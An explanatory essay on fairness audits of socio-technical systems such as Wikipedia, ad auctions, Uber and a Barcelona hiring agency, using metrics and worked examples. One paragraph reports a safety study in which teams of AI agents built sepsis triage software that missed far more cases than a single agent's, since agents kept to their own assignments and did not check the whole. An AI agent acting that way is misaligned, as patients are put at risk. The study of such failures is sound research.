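# Auditing socio-technical systems for fairness when no single algorithm is biased

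## What is a socio-technical system, and how can it be unfair without a biased algorithm?

Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit, has far more biographies of men than of women. *L’équité dans les machines sociales* (Damadi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on fairness in such systems, puts the share about women at 17.9% in July 2019. It has risen slowly since. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write missing articles about women, counted 435,186 women among the 2,135,812 biographies in the English edition on 20 June 2026, or 20.38%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, puts the share at 19%, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (bdnews24.com, 2026). The article does not specify which language editions this covers. The gap also varies by field. Among biology professors at leading US research universities, women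 were 25% more likely than men to have a biography in 2024, according to research reviewed in *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), from Wikipedia's community newspaper.

Wikipedia has rules about who may have a biography, and bots can help check submissions, but no software decides who gets one. The gap in who has a biography results from a very large number of separate choices by volunteers. This makes Wikipedia an awkward case for research on algorithmic fairness, which developed around automated decisions and in which researchers usually look for a faulty model to repair. Damadi calls systems like Wikipedia a blind spot of that research and says scholars left them aside because there was no algorithm to blame and correct.

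### People, rules and software

A socio-technical system is one whose results come from people, rules and software acting together. The idea comes from the study of organisations, where researchers argued for examining a technology and its users together. Hiring at a large company is an example. Someone writes the advertisement, software ranks the applications, a recruiter reads some of them and a manager interviews a few people. Who gets hired depends on all of these steps.

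A social machine is a socio-technical system in which many users interact on a shared digital platform. Examples include Wikipedia, marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber, social media sites such as Reddit, and online multiplayer games. Broadly, people do the creative work and computers do the administration. In *Fairness in social machines*, Damadi and Davoust (2026) reviewed 196 papers that report bias in such systems and concluded that the biases arise from complex interactions among users rather than from isolated algorithms.

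A single scoring tool is easier to examine. COMPAS is software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the US criminal justice system uses it to support decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's error rates differed between Black and white people. To make that comparison, an auditor needs each person's score and a later record of whether the person reoffended. If the errors fall unevenly, the auditor can look for the cause in the data or the formula, and the developer can change either one or adjust the scores afterwards. COMPAS is also part of a larger system, since judges and officials decide how to use the score, but the tool can be tested separately. Wikipedia's biographies have no training data or scoring formula, so the usual causes and repairs do not apply to them.

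Many platforms fall in between. On TaskRabbit and Fiverr, where customers hire people for small jobs, researchers found that workers they perceived as Black received worse ratings than equally qualified workers they perceived as white. Both sites rank workers with an algorithm that aggregates customers' ratings. The algorithm could apply the same formula to every worker and still pass customers' prejudices on to the search results. Damadi points out that in such a case it is hard to separate the algorithm from the social part of the system.

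A component test is a fairness test of one algorithm or step alone, such as a comparison of COMPAS's error rates across racial groups. A process audit is an independent examination of the whole chain of rules, human decisions and software that leads to an outcome. A process-level intervention is a change to rules, roles, interfaces or working habits, rather than a change inside one algorithm. For example, when a computer science conference began hiding authors' names from peer reviewers, prestigious authors' scores fell noticeably, even though no algorithm had changed.

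### How a Wikipedia article comes to exist

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, with or without an account. Any other editor, or a bot (a program that edits automatically), can undo, or "revert", the change. What may stay depends above all on notability, Wikipedia's rule for which people and subjects may have an article. Roughly, independent and reliable publications must already have covered the person in some depth. Many newcomers submit a draft, which a volunteer reviewer accepts or declines. According to bdnews24.com, reviewers turned down drafts about the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland before she won a Nobel Prize. An editor who thinks an existing article breaks the rules can nominate it for deletion, and others then debate the nomination on a public page until an experienced editor closes the discussion. Bots make about 20% of all edits, and a machine-learning tool flags suspicious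 changes for volunteers on patrol, who decide whether to revert them.

Unequal coverage can arise at any of these points even if no program is faulty and nobody intends it. Volunteers choose their own subjects, and they are not a cross-section of the public. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examined 800 pairings of an article with one of its most active editors. In 14.2% of them the editor publicly identified as female, and in 67.9% the available data placed the editor in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Many editors do not state their gender, so the figure for women is only a rough guide, but it points to a large imbalance.

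The notability rule can reproduce inequality in the sources it relies on. If newspapers and reference books have written less about women than about men with similar careers, a rule that depends on published coverage will admit fewer women, even if every editor applies it identically to both sexes. Inequality can also arise when nobody writes a biography in the first place. The total number of biographies is the same whether one was never written, declined as a draft or deleted after a debate, but the remedies would differ.

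### Kinds of harm

A numerical disparity is not in itself a harm, so it helps to specify who loses what. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five kinds. The scheme was meant for algorithms, but Damadi applies it to social machines, reasoning that it describes harm from the interplay of technology and social factors, which does not require a prominent algorithm. Most of the Wikipedia examples below come from Damadi's thesis.

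**Representational harm** occurs when a system's content omits, stereotypes or demeans a group. The shortage of women's biographies on Wikipedia is one example. Another is that women's biographies contain more about spouses and children, while men's contain more about their own activities and achievements. Wikipedia's categories once had the same effect. Editors kept men in "American novelists" but moved women to a subcategory for female novelists, as if novelists were male by default. Editors have since corrected this.

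**Allocative harm** occurs when a group is denied resources or opportunities. Shelby and colleagues tie it to areas that affect material well-being, such as housing, jobs and credit, so the term fits hiring better than an encyclopedia. In the nearest Wikipedia example, volunteer patrollers watch edits by people without accounts more closely than those by registered editors and revert them more often, which denies these people opportunities to contribute. The flagging software may be unbiased. One possible explanation is that the patrollers' screen shows who has no account, and the patrollers act on that.

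**Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another. Speech recognition is the standard example. One study found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Damadi applies the concept to Wikipedia by treating a biography as a service that raises a person's visibility and reputation, and women receive this service less often than men.

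**Interpersonal harm** covers damage that technology does to relations between people, including harassment, loss of privacy and loss of reputation. On Wikipedia, it happens when someone rewrites a person's biography in excessively negative terms to hurt them.

**Societal harm** is large-scale harm to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment. It includes dominant ideas crowding out other ways of knowing. Damadi describes a Wikipedia article about a plant used in traditional Chinese medicine. Editors removed every mention of the plant's traditional medicinal uses and every reference except one Western scientific paper. Damadi classifies this as representational harm, but it fits societal harm at least as well, and Shelby and colleagues expect such overlaps. It is debatable whether the edits were harmful at all, since Wikipedia has strict rules about sources for medical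 claims.

The small number of women who edit Wikipedia is a familiar complaint, but it is not on the list because it is not in itself a harm under these definitions. Damadi treats it as a symptom of other problems and a possible cause of further ones. A causal network of harms (a diagram of causes, observed biases and resulting harms) can record such links.

### Four measures of fairness

The standard measures of fairness come from the study of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan. Damadi applies them to Wikipedia by treating the whole encyclopedia, at one moment, as if it were a single decision-maker. The input is a person, and the output is whether that person has a biography. The correct output depends on whether the person is notable. This is a simplification, because nobody makes most of these decisions, but it lets an auditor use the same measures on a social machine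 as on a scoring tool.

Let *A* be a person's group, *w* for women and *m* for men. Let *Y* = 1 if the person deserves the good outcome, and *Ŷ* = 1 if the person receives it. The notation *P*( … | … ) means the proportion of the people described after the bar for whom the statement before the bar is true. The table below shows who deserves an article and who has one among 200 invented people, half of them women.

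| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve an article and have one | 30 | 45 |
| Deserve an article but have none | 10 | 15 |
| Do not deserve an article but have one | 3 | 8 |
| Do not deserve an article and have none | 57 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

**Demographic parity** means that every group receives the good outcome at the same rate:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *w*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *m*)

In the table, 33% of the 100 women and 53% of the 100 men have an article, so demographic parity fails.

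The **disparate impact ratio** turns the same comparison into one number, by dividing one group's selection rate by the reference group's:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *w*) ÷ *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *m*) = 0.33 ÷ 0.53 = 0.62

A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below it calls for a closer look but does not prove discrimination. In a small group, chance alone can push the ratio below 0.80.

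**Equal opportunity** means that those who deserve the good outcome receive it at the same rate in every group:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *w*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *m*)

Among people who deserve an article, 30 of the 40 women and 45 of the 60 men have one. Both rates are 75%, so the table satisfies equal opportunity even though it violates demographic parity.

**Equalized odds** is stricter. It requires equal rates among the deserving and also among the undeserving:

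*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *w*) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *m*), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

Deserving women and men have articles at equal rates, as before. Among the undeserving, 3 of 60 women (5%) and 8 of 40 men (20%) have one. This violates equalized odds, because undeserving men are four times as likely as undeserving women to have an article by mistake.

If editors now delete six of the eight undeserved articles about men, the men's rate of undeserved articles drops to 2 in 40, or 5%, and equalized odds holds. But 47 men still have an article, compared with 33 women, and the ratio of 0.70 is still below the warning level. The remaining gap exists entirely because 60 men and only 40 women met the standard in the first place. An auditor who trusts the standard can stop there, but one who suspects that it favours men still has a gap to investigate. Damadi notes that the two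 kinds of measure would agree only if the notability criteria changed so that equal proportions of men and women met them.

Each kind of measure has a known weakness. A system can reach demographic parity by accepting unqualified people from one group. Equal opportunity can leave an old injustice in place. Damadi imagines a university with 55 places, for which 200 men but only 20 women qualify because girls had poorer access to basic schooling. Admitting 50 men and 5 women takes a quarter of the qualified people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity, but the next generation starts from much the same position.

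Counting Wikipedia biographies by gender is a test of demographic parity. Anyone who objects that only 20.38% are about women is assuming that about half should be. If all the other biographies are about men, and there are equal numbers of men and women to choose from, the disparate impact ratio is about 0.26. That fails the four-fifths rule, but the rule was made for employers, who have a list of applicants, and Wikipedia has no such list. Equal opportunity and equalized odds would be more informative, but they require agreement on who deserves an article, and researchers who measured notability in different ways have reached opposite conclusions about whether Wikipedia treats women unfairly.

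## Why can every part pass a fairness test while the whole system fails?

An auditor can apply the measures above to one step of a system or to its final outcomes, and the two tests can produce opposite results. Component tests are popular because they need less data and because, when one fails, someone can usually fix the problem. A pass is harder to interpret, since gaps too small to fail a test can add up over several steps, and fair parts can interact in unfair ways. A test can also leave out the people who act on a program's output, or accept a neutral rule without measuring whom it favours.

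### Small gaps multiply

Suppose a company hires in four stages. Software ranks the applications, a recruiter reads the highest-ranked ones, a second recruiter phones some of the applicants, and a manager interviews those who remain. 10,000 women and 10,000 men apply. At each stage, 50% of the remaining men and 46.5% of the remaining women advance. The disparate impact ratio of each stage is 0.465 ÷ 0.50 = 0.93, well above the warning level of 0.80.

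| Stage | Women left | Men left | Ratio for this stage | Ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,650 | 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2,162 | 2,500 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1,005 | 1,250 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 468 | 625 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The chance of passing all four stages is the product of the chances at each one, so the ratios multiply too:

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.75

All four stages pass, but the process as a whole falls below the warning level. To keep the whole at 0.80, each of four equal stages would need a ratio of about 0.95, and each of seven about 0.97. A threshold meant for a complete hiring decision is too lenient for a single stage. Galdón-Clavell (2026) warns in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, that gaps can compound this way in real hiring.

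The ratios at each stage always multiply, but this does harm only if the gaps mostly run in the same direction. A ratio of 0.93 at one stage and 1.08 at the next gives an overall ratio of about 1.00. Accumulation is also fairly easy to detect, because comparing the people who applied with those who got jobs gives the overall ratio directly. To do this, the auditor needs records that follow the same people from application to hiring. If the software company, the recruiters and the managers each keep separate records, each can truthfully report a ratio of 0.93, and none of them may notice the larger overall gap.

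### Fair parts can combine unfairly

Unfairness can also arise when no part has any gap at all. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this mainly for individual fairness, a standard that compares people instead of groups. It requires that two people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of the good outcome. In symbols, for any two people *u* and *v*,

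|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*)

where *p* is a person's chance of the good outcome and *D* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two differ in what matters for the task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, *D* is 0 and their chances must be equal.

One of their examples is an auction for a single advertising space on a web page. The numbers here are invented. One advertiser offers technology jobs and the other delivers groceries. Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the jobs, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with a probability of 0.8. The grocer has good evidence that Anna is likelier to order, so it bids for her with a probability of 0.6 and for Ben with a probability of 0.2. If the two differ by at least 0.4 as grocery customers, the grocer meets the standard as well. But the grocer offers more money and wins whenever both bid. Anna and Ben see the job advertisement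 only when the job advertiser bids and the grocer does not:

Anna: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Ben is twice as likely as Anna to see the job advertisement. If Anna is a typical woman and Ben a typical man, the disparate impact ratio is 0.50. An auditor who examined only the job advertiser's bids would calculate a ratio of 1.00.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any rule for choosing the winner, and any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. The theorem does not show how often this happens. In the example, the unfairness disappears if the job advertiser outbids the grocer, because Anna and Ben then both see the job advertisement 80% of the time.

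A simple repair is for the platform to pick one of the advertisers at random and let only that one bid. With even odds, Anna and Ben each see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. This changes the rules of the auction but not either advertiser's program. However, the space stays empty more often. Anna sees some advertisement 70% of the time instead of 92%, and Ben 50% instead of 84%.

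Fixing one component can leave some of the unfairness in place. Suppose the grocer bids mostly for mothers, and the job advertiser notices that its advertisement reaches too few women. It raises its bids for women until equal shares of women and men see the advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the extra displays may go to women without children, for whom there is less competition, while few go to mothers. The advertisement would then pass a fairness test by gender. The job advertiser might not be able to check whether mothers are seeing it, because employers' data rarely include parental status and the law may forbid employers to collect it.

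An audit's result also depends on which outcome the auditor measures. Suppose two colleges decide independently but use the same admission rule, which accepts every strong applicant, 75% of average ones and 50% of weak ones. Half of group A are strong and half are weak, while everyone in group B is average. Each college accepts 75% of both groups, so each satisfies demographic parity. But most applicants need a place at only one of the colleges. If everyone applies to both, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B get at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as a technicality, because the second application brings individuals' chances closer together. More serious cases arise when a student needs two different things, such as admission and enough financial aid to accept it.

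Dwork and Ilvento also showed that carefully combining seemingly unfair parts can produce a fair system. A component's test result therefore does not prove that the whole system is fair or unfair.

### A job advertisement that men saw more often

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for this kind of competition on a real platform. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and ran its advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries. The advertisement read "Information about STEM careers" and was set to be shown to both men and women aged 18 and over. The website first offered at most $0.20 per click, then raised the limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement after a week.

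Facebook displayed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, which is 22% fewer. The difference was largest among people aged 35 to 44, with women shown the advertisement 31% fewer times than men.

Lambrecht and Tucker first tested three obvious explanations for why fewer women than men saw the advertisement, and found support for none. Women who saw it clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of displays against 0.131%), which is evidence against the software having responded to a lack of interest among women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, so they should not have been harder to find there. Measures of women's education, employment and legal equality in each country did not explain the gap, as they might have if the software's choices reflected local prejudice.

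Price fitted the evidence better. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers were about five cents higher on average for women. The premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, roughly the ages at which the gap in displays was widest. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping baskets, so shops may have good commercial reasons to pay more for women's attention. A website with the same bid limit for everyone would then lose more of the auctions for women. Because it would win only the auctions within that limit, this would also explain why the website paid almost exactly the same price per click for both sexes, about 12 cents.

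This is close to the auction with Anna and Ben, but the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see Facebook's software or other companies' bids, and they call their explanation suggestive, not conclusive. They repeated the test in the United States on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter, and men received more displays on all three. On Instagram, men also clicked more often, so the software there may have been following users' behaviour. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, advertised to high-school students on social media and found that girls received 24 fewer displays than boys on average. Displays to girls and boys cost the same, so price cannot explain that gap. Competition between advertisers is a plausible cause of such gaps, but probably not the only one, and a platform's own software may contribute.

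If the price explanation is right, publishing Facebook's code would not have helped much. Lambrecht and Tucker note that a regulator would have found a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down, which seems reasonable. On this explanation, the unequal result came from that program together with the spending of companies that had nothing to do with jobs. Lambrecht and Tucker also tried to correct the imbalance with separate campaigns for women and men. Facebook refused to run them because its rules against deliberate discrimination, which it linked to US law, did not allow a job advertisement to exclude either sex, even to correct an unintended imbalance.

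Teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can fail in a similar way, although the research concerns safety, not fairness. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' software caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with two less capable ones. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own assignments and often did not check or repair the whole. Having agents review one another's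 work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

### The test can stop at the edge of the software

The job advertiser's settings were a poor guide to who would see its advertisement because they did not account for the other bidders. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) treats this kind of omission as a general weakness of research on fair algorithms. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. The paper argues that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and workplaces, so a program cannot be fair on its own. It describes five "traps" for people who forget this, and most of the examples below come from it.

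| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The test covers only part of the system that has to be fair | Designers promise that a risk score will treat racial groups alike, but judges follow the score only some of the time |
| Portability | People reuse a tool in a setting that it does not suit | French engineers' lights and generators failed in West Africa, because the engineers had not considered how villages shared and paid for electricity |
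| Formalism | A formula replaces the full meaning of fairness | Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, but a formula based on outcomes cannot distinguish the two |
| Ripple effect | A new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it | A judge who sees a score before deciding may defer to it, or may resent it as interference |
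| Solutionism | Nobody considers a remedy without technology | If defendants miss court dates because they are poor, paying their bus fares might help more than predicting who will miss one |

The framing trap is the most relevant to component tests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a tool like COMPAS recommends release for 60% of both Black and white defendants. Judges detain everyone the tool recommends detaining, but they accept 95% of its release recommendations for white defendants and only 75% of those for Black defendants. The courts then release 57% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.79, even though the ratio for the tool's recommendations is 1.00.

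Software that checks only the four-fifths rule falls into the formalism trap because it leaves out most of the legal question. Selbst and colleagues point out that in US law a ratio below 0.80 is only the first step. A court then asks whether the employer's test relates to the job, and whether the employer turned down an equally effective alternative that discriminated less.

An audit that looks beyond the software has to stop somewhere, because judges depend on police, police on laws, and laws on voters, and nobody can audit all of that. Selbst and colleagues accept that some simplification is necessary. They recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, such as the score and the judge, and being clear about what is left out. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that organisations could not work without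 simplifying. In their view, the mistake is to leave out something that matters, and people in different positions will disagree about what that is. Both papers argue mainly from theory and cases, so they give reasons to look beyond the software but don't estimate how often a narrow test misleads.

### Neutral rules can have unequal effects

Even an auditor who examines the software, the customers and the workers can find a gap between groups without finding discrimination in the usual sense. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men. Uber's software assigned trips without considering a driver's gender, and the researchers, some of whom had worked for Uber, found no sign that discrimination by customers contributed to the gap.

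Cook and colleagues attributed the whole pay gap to three causes. About half came from speed, because men drove 2.2% faster on average and so completed more trips. A third came from experience. Drivers learn with practice which trips to take and where to wait, and the average man had made more trips. Women learned as quickly as men from the same number of trips, but they drove fewer hours a week and were more likely to leave Uber. The rest came from location, because men drove more in places with higher prices and shorter waits. Women were less likely to work in unsafe areas, some of which paid well, mostly because they lived elsewhere and drove near home. Cook and colleagues concluded that differences in preferences and constraints can sustain a pay gap even without discrimination.

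Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, accept these figures but reject the conclusion, arguing that discrimination could lie behind all three causes. Participation rates for men and women differed by a factor of 2.7, far more striking than the 7% pay gap, and the study did not examine whether harassment by passengers drove women away. Driving faster raises the risk of accidents, but the software that matches drivers with passengers does not directly account for this. If women avoid some areas because those areas are unsafe, the pay gap perpetuates a burden that society already places on women.

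Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's point about speed shows how much the pay gap depends on design. Uber's system rewards the number of trips a driver completes, but it could give more weight to safety. Neither rule would use gender, yet the two would produce different pay gaps. Their other two points are weaker. They suggest that the study overlooked harassment as a possible reason women left, but they have no data showing that it was. They also concede that safety may affect matching indirectly through passengers' ratings, although they doubt that passengers judge the risk well.

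They suggest that the two sides can act without first agreeing on the word "discrimination". Uber could warn drivers who speed, make harassment easier to report, and teach new drivers the strategies that others learn by experience. Each measure addresses a cause that Cook and colleagues identified.

Neutral rules can have large effects even without software. Many companies recruit through their employees' acquaintances. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a study in which mostly white firms that relied on such referrals were nearly 75% less likely to hire a Black worker than if they had advertised in newspapers. A firm could treat every applicant identically and still have this problem, because referrals determine who hears about the job.

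### Is a gap unfair if nobody caused it?

Someone could accept all these findings and still object to calling the results unfair. If nobody intended a gap and no rule mentions gender or race, the gap may be unfortunate, but it isn't clear that anyone has done wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a well-known version of this argument in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He held that only conduct can be just or unjust, and that nobody hands out market incomes, which result from countless separate decisions. On this view, the resulting pattern of incomes, like a drought, is neither just nor unjust.

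The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued the opposite in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car, which she needs to reach her job from the places she can afford. She then finds a suitable flat, but the landlord requires three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children may become homeless, though nobody has broken the law or set out to harm her. Young calls Sandy's position a structural injustice, meaning that ordinary social processes expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities.

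Young did not think that the developer or the landlord was guilty. She distinguished blame for a past wrongful act from responsibility for changing an unjust process. She argued that everyone whose actions help sustain such a process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, and that people with more power to change it have more responsibility. By this reasoning, a Wikipedia volunteer who correctly declines a draft about a little-documented woman would have done nothing wrong, but would still share some responsibility for the rules that led to the decision.

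The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected to this separation. On her view, an injustice can begin with no one to blame, but people who have a duty to help change the process and do nothing eventually deserve blame for neglecting that duty. This makes audits more morally important than Young's account suggests, because people have less excuse for ignoring a gap once someone has shown them what produces it.

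Hayek's argument is also weaker for platforms than for a whole economy. Uber sets the terms on which drivers earn money, Facebook runs the auction for its advertising space, and Wikipedia's editors can rewrite the notability rule. Keeping a rule after learning its effects is a form of conduct, even if adopting it was innocent. But Young's account does not make every gap an injustice. Sandy may lose her home, whereas a scientist without a Wikipedia biography loses some visibility, which is much less obviously a deprivation. Finding that a rule disadvantages women also does not settle whether to change it. The notability rule keeps out self-promotion and claims that nobody can verify, and any replacement would have to keep these out too.

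## What did an audit of a whole hiring process find that the overall figures hid?

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, helps employers fill vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a private company's recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell audited this service from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's decision instead of testing the platform alone. Overall, women and men were about equally likely to get a job, but women were less likely to be shortlisted for full-time jobs and for all jobs except the lowest-paid. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records.

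### Seven stages and few records

| Stage | Who or what decides | What goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | The employer sets the requirements, pay and hours | Any check of the requirements for bias, since the agency has no set procedure for one |
| 2. Assignment | The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | Anything that would let the agency compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Choice of search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | The keywords |
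| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The filters the analyst used; the company also keeps its matching method secret |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the profiles that match | The make-up of the group that the search excluded |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reads the profiles and chooses | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Hiring | The employer interviews people and decides | Most of what happens after the shortlist |

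A single analyst chooses the search terms, reads the profiles and draws up the shortlist, all without written criteria. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records whether they do, so an analyst could exclude every woman from a search undetected. Analysts could also exclude women by accident, because many Spanish job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. Depending on how TalentClue matches words, a search for *camarero* (waiter) might miss a woman who calls herself a *camarera*.

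### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

The records contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force, using official survey data. She then calculated disparate impact ratios for the steps of the process and repeated the calculation within narrower groups, such as full-time vacancies or a single salary band. She tested whether each gap could plausibly be due to chance. Finally, she compared the results across years.

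Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. These shares can be turned into a ratio of women's chances to men's:

(49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) ≈ 0.93

That is well above the warning level of 0.80. The result changes when shortlisting is the outcome and the entries are divided by job type or age.

| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
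|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The ratio for the middle salary band is 7.43 ÷ 9.45 = 0.786, just below the warning level of 0.80. A rate of 7.56% for women, instead of 7.43%, would have reached that level. The top band passes at 0.829, but the two results are too similar to treat one as unfair and the other as fine. The rates for the oldest group give a ratio of 0.78 rather than the published 0.77, which does not affect the conclusion.

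The gender gap clearly stands out only in the oldest group. Galdón-Clavell describes it as widening with age, but the ratio shows no steady trend across the younger groups. It is 0.94 for candidates aged 16 to 25, 0.87 for those aged 26 to 35 and 0.93 for those aged 36 to 45.

Shortlisting also changed the share of women in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. By the same calculation as above, women were about 0.46 times as likely as men to be shortlisted, a far lower ratio than any in the table. Women's share also fell in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics. In healthcare it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, so men were about 0.78 times as likely as women to be shortlisted. The other fifteen sectors showed no significant change.

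Pay differed before anyone drew up a shortlist. The vacancies matched to women offered an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men, a gap of €1,147. Women looking for work in lower-paying sectors can't fully explain this, because the gap persisted within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. It was largest in internet and technology, at €2,012. But the sectors are broad (technology includes both receptionists and programmers), so the comparison does not show that women were matched to worse jobs than equally qualified men.

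The overall hiring figure hid these differences. It counted a part-time job at €14,000 and a full-time job at €25,000 as the same success, and in it gaps against women in some sectors offset gaps against men in others. It also measured final hiring, and Galdón-Clavell notes, in discussing age, that gaps in shortlisting can shrink before that decision. In the invented four-stage example above, the gaps accumulated instead.

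A comparison of selection rates cannot detect a group that never enters the process. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, yet five years of records contain none. They may not have registered, or analysts and employers may have excluded them. But their total absence could also mean that someone removed them from the data or that the system did not store their ages properly. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges this and argues that such a fault would itself be a finding, because it would prevent anyone from checking how the agency treats older people. That is reasonable, but a fault in the records would not show that older people were excluded from jobs.

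### What could explain the gaps

Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the TalentClue platform matched and ranked people, so the audit does not show that its algorithm was unbiased. The gaps could come from the candidates' qualifications, the platform, the analysts or a combination of these, and the available data are not enough to separate them. Barcelona Activa is therefore a good example of why auditors should look at a whole process, but not a proven case of unfairness without a biased algorithm.

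The mix of vacancies could also produce a gap. Suppose the search for one vacancy returns 80 women and 20 men, and the search for another returns 20 women and 80 men. The analyst shortlists 5% of each sex for the first job and 10% of each sex for the second. In total, 6 of 100 women and 9 of 100 men reach a shortlist, a ratio of 0.67, even though the ratio for each vacancy is 1.00. Comparing women and men matched to the same vacancy would rule this out, but the audit does not report such a comparison. If this explanation were right, the next question would be why women more often competed for vacancies where a smaller share of candidates was shortlisted.

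Candidates' preferences may explain the gap in full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that they cannot, because analysts choose the matches. But candidates may state their preferences in their profiles, and one of the audit's charts describes the vacancies as roles people "applied to".

The records also lack skills, experience and detailed qualifications, so nobody can calculate equal opportunity, a measure that requires knowing who deserved a place on the shortlist. They do include education level, and candidates with degrees or advanced vocational training reached the shortlist 40% to 42% less often than high-school graduates. Employers may have been filling entry-level jobs and regarded these candidates as overqualified. Women made up 58% to 62% of candidates in several of the higher education categories, so a preference for less educated candidates would lower women's chances even if nobody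 considered gender.

Several results rest on weak data. The significance tests treat entries as independent, but one person can account for many of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist in 3.51% of cases, compared with 11.89% for men, but that 3.51% is only ten of 285 entries. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers. It forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, so one or two would be expected at that rate, and zero is not surprising.

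Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack information on gender, but also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would be nearly all of the 497,000. She gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% for the 242 candidates from outside the EU, but forwarding even one of them would make the rate 0.41%. She rightly labels the results on origin and on non-binary candidates as indicative only. The reassuring hiring figure needs a similar warning, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions and the audit does not include the number of people hired. If that number was small, a real gap between women and men could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

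### Would a New York audit have passed this system?

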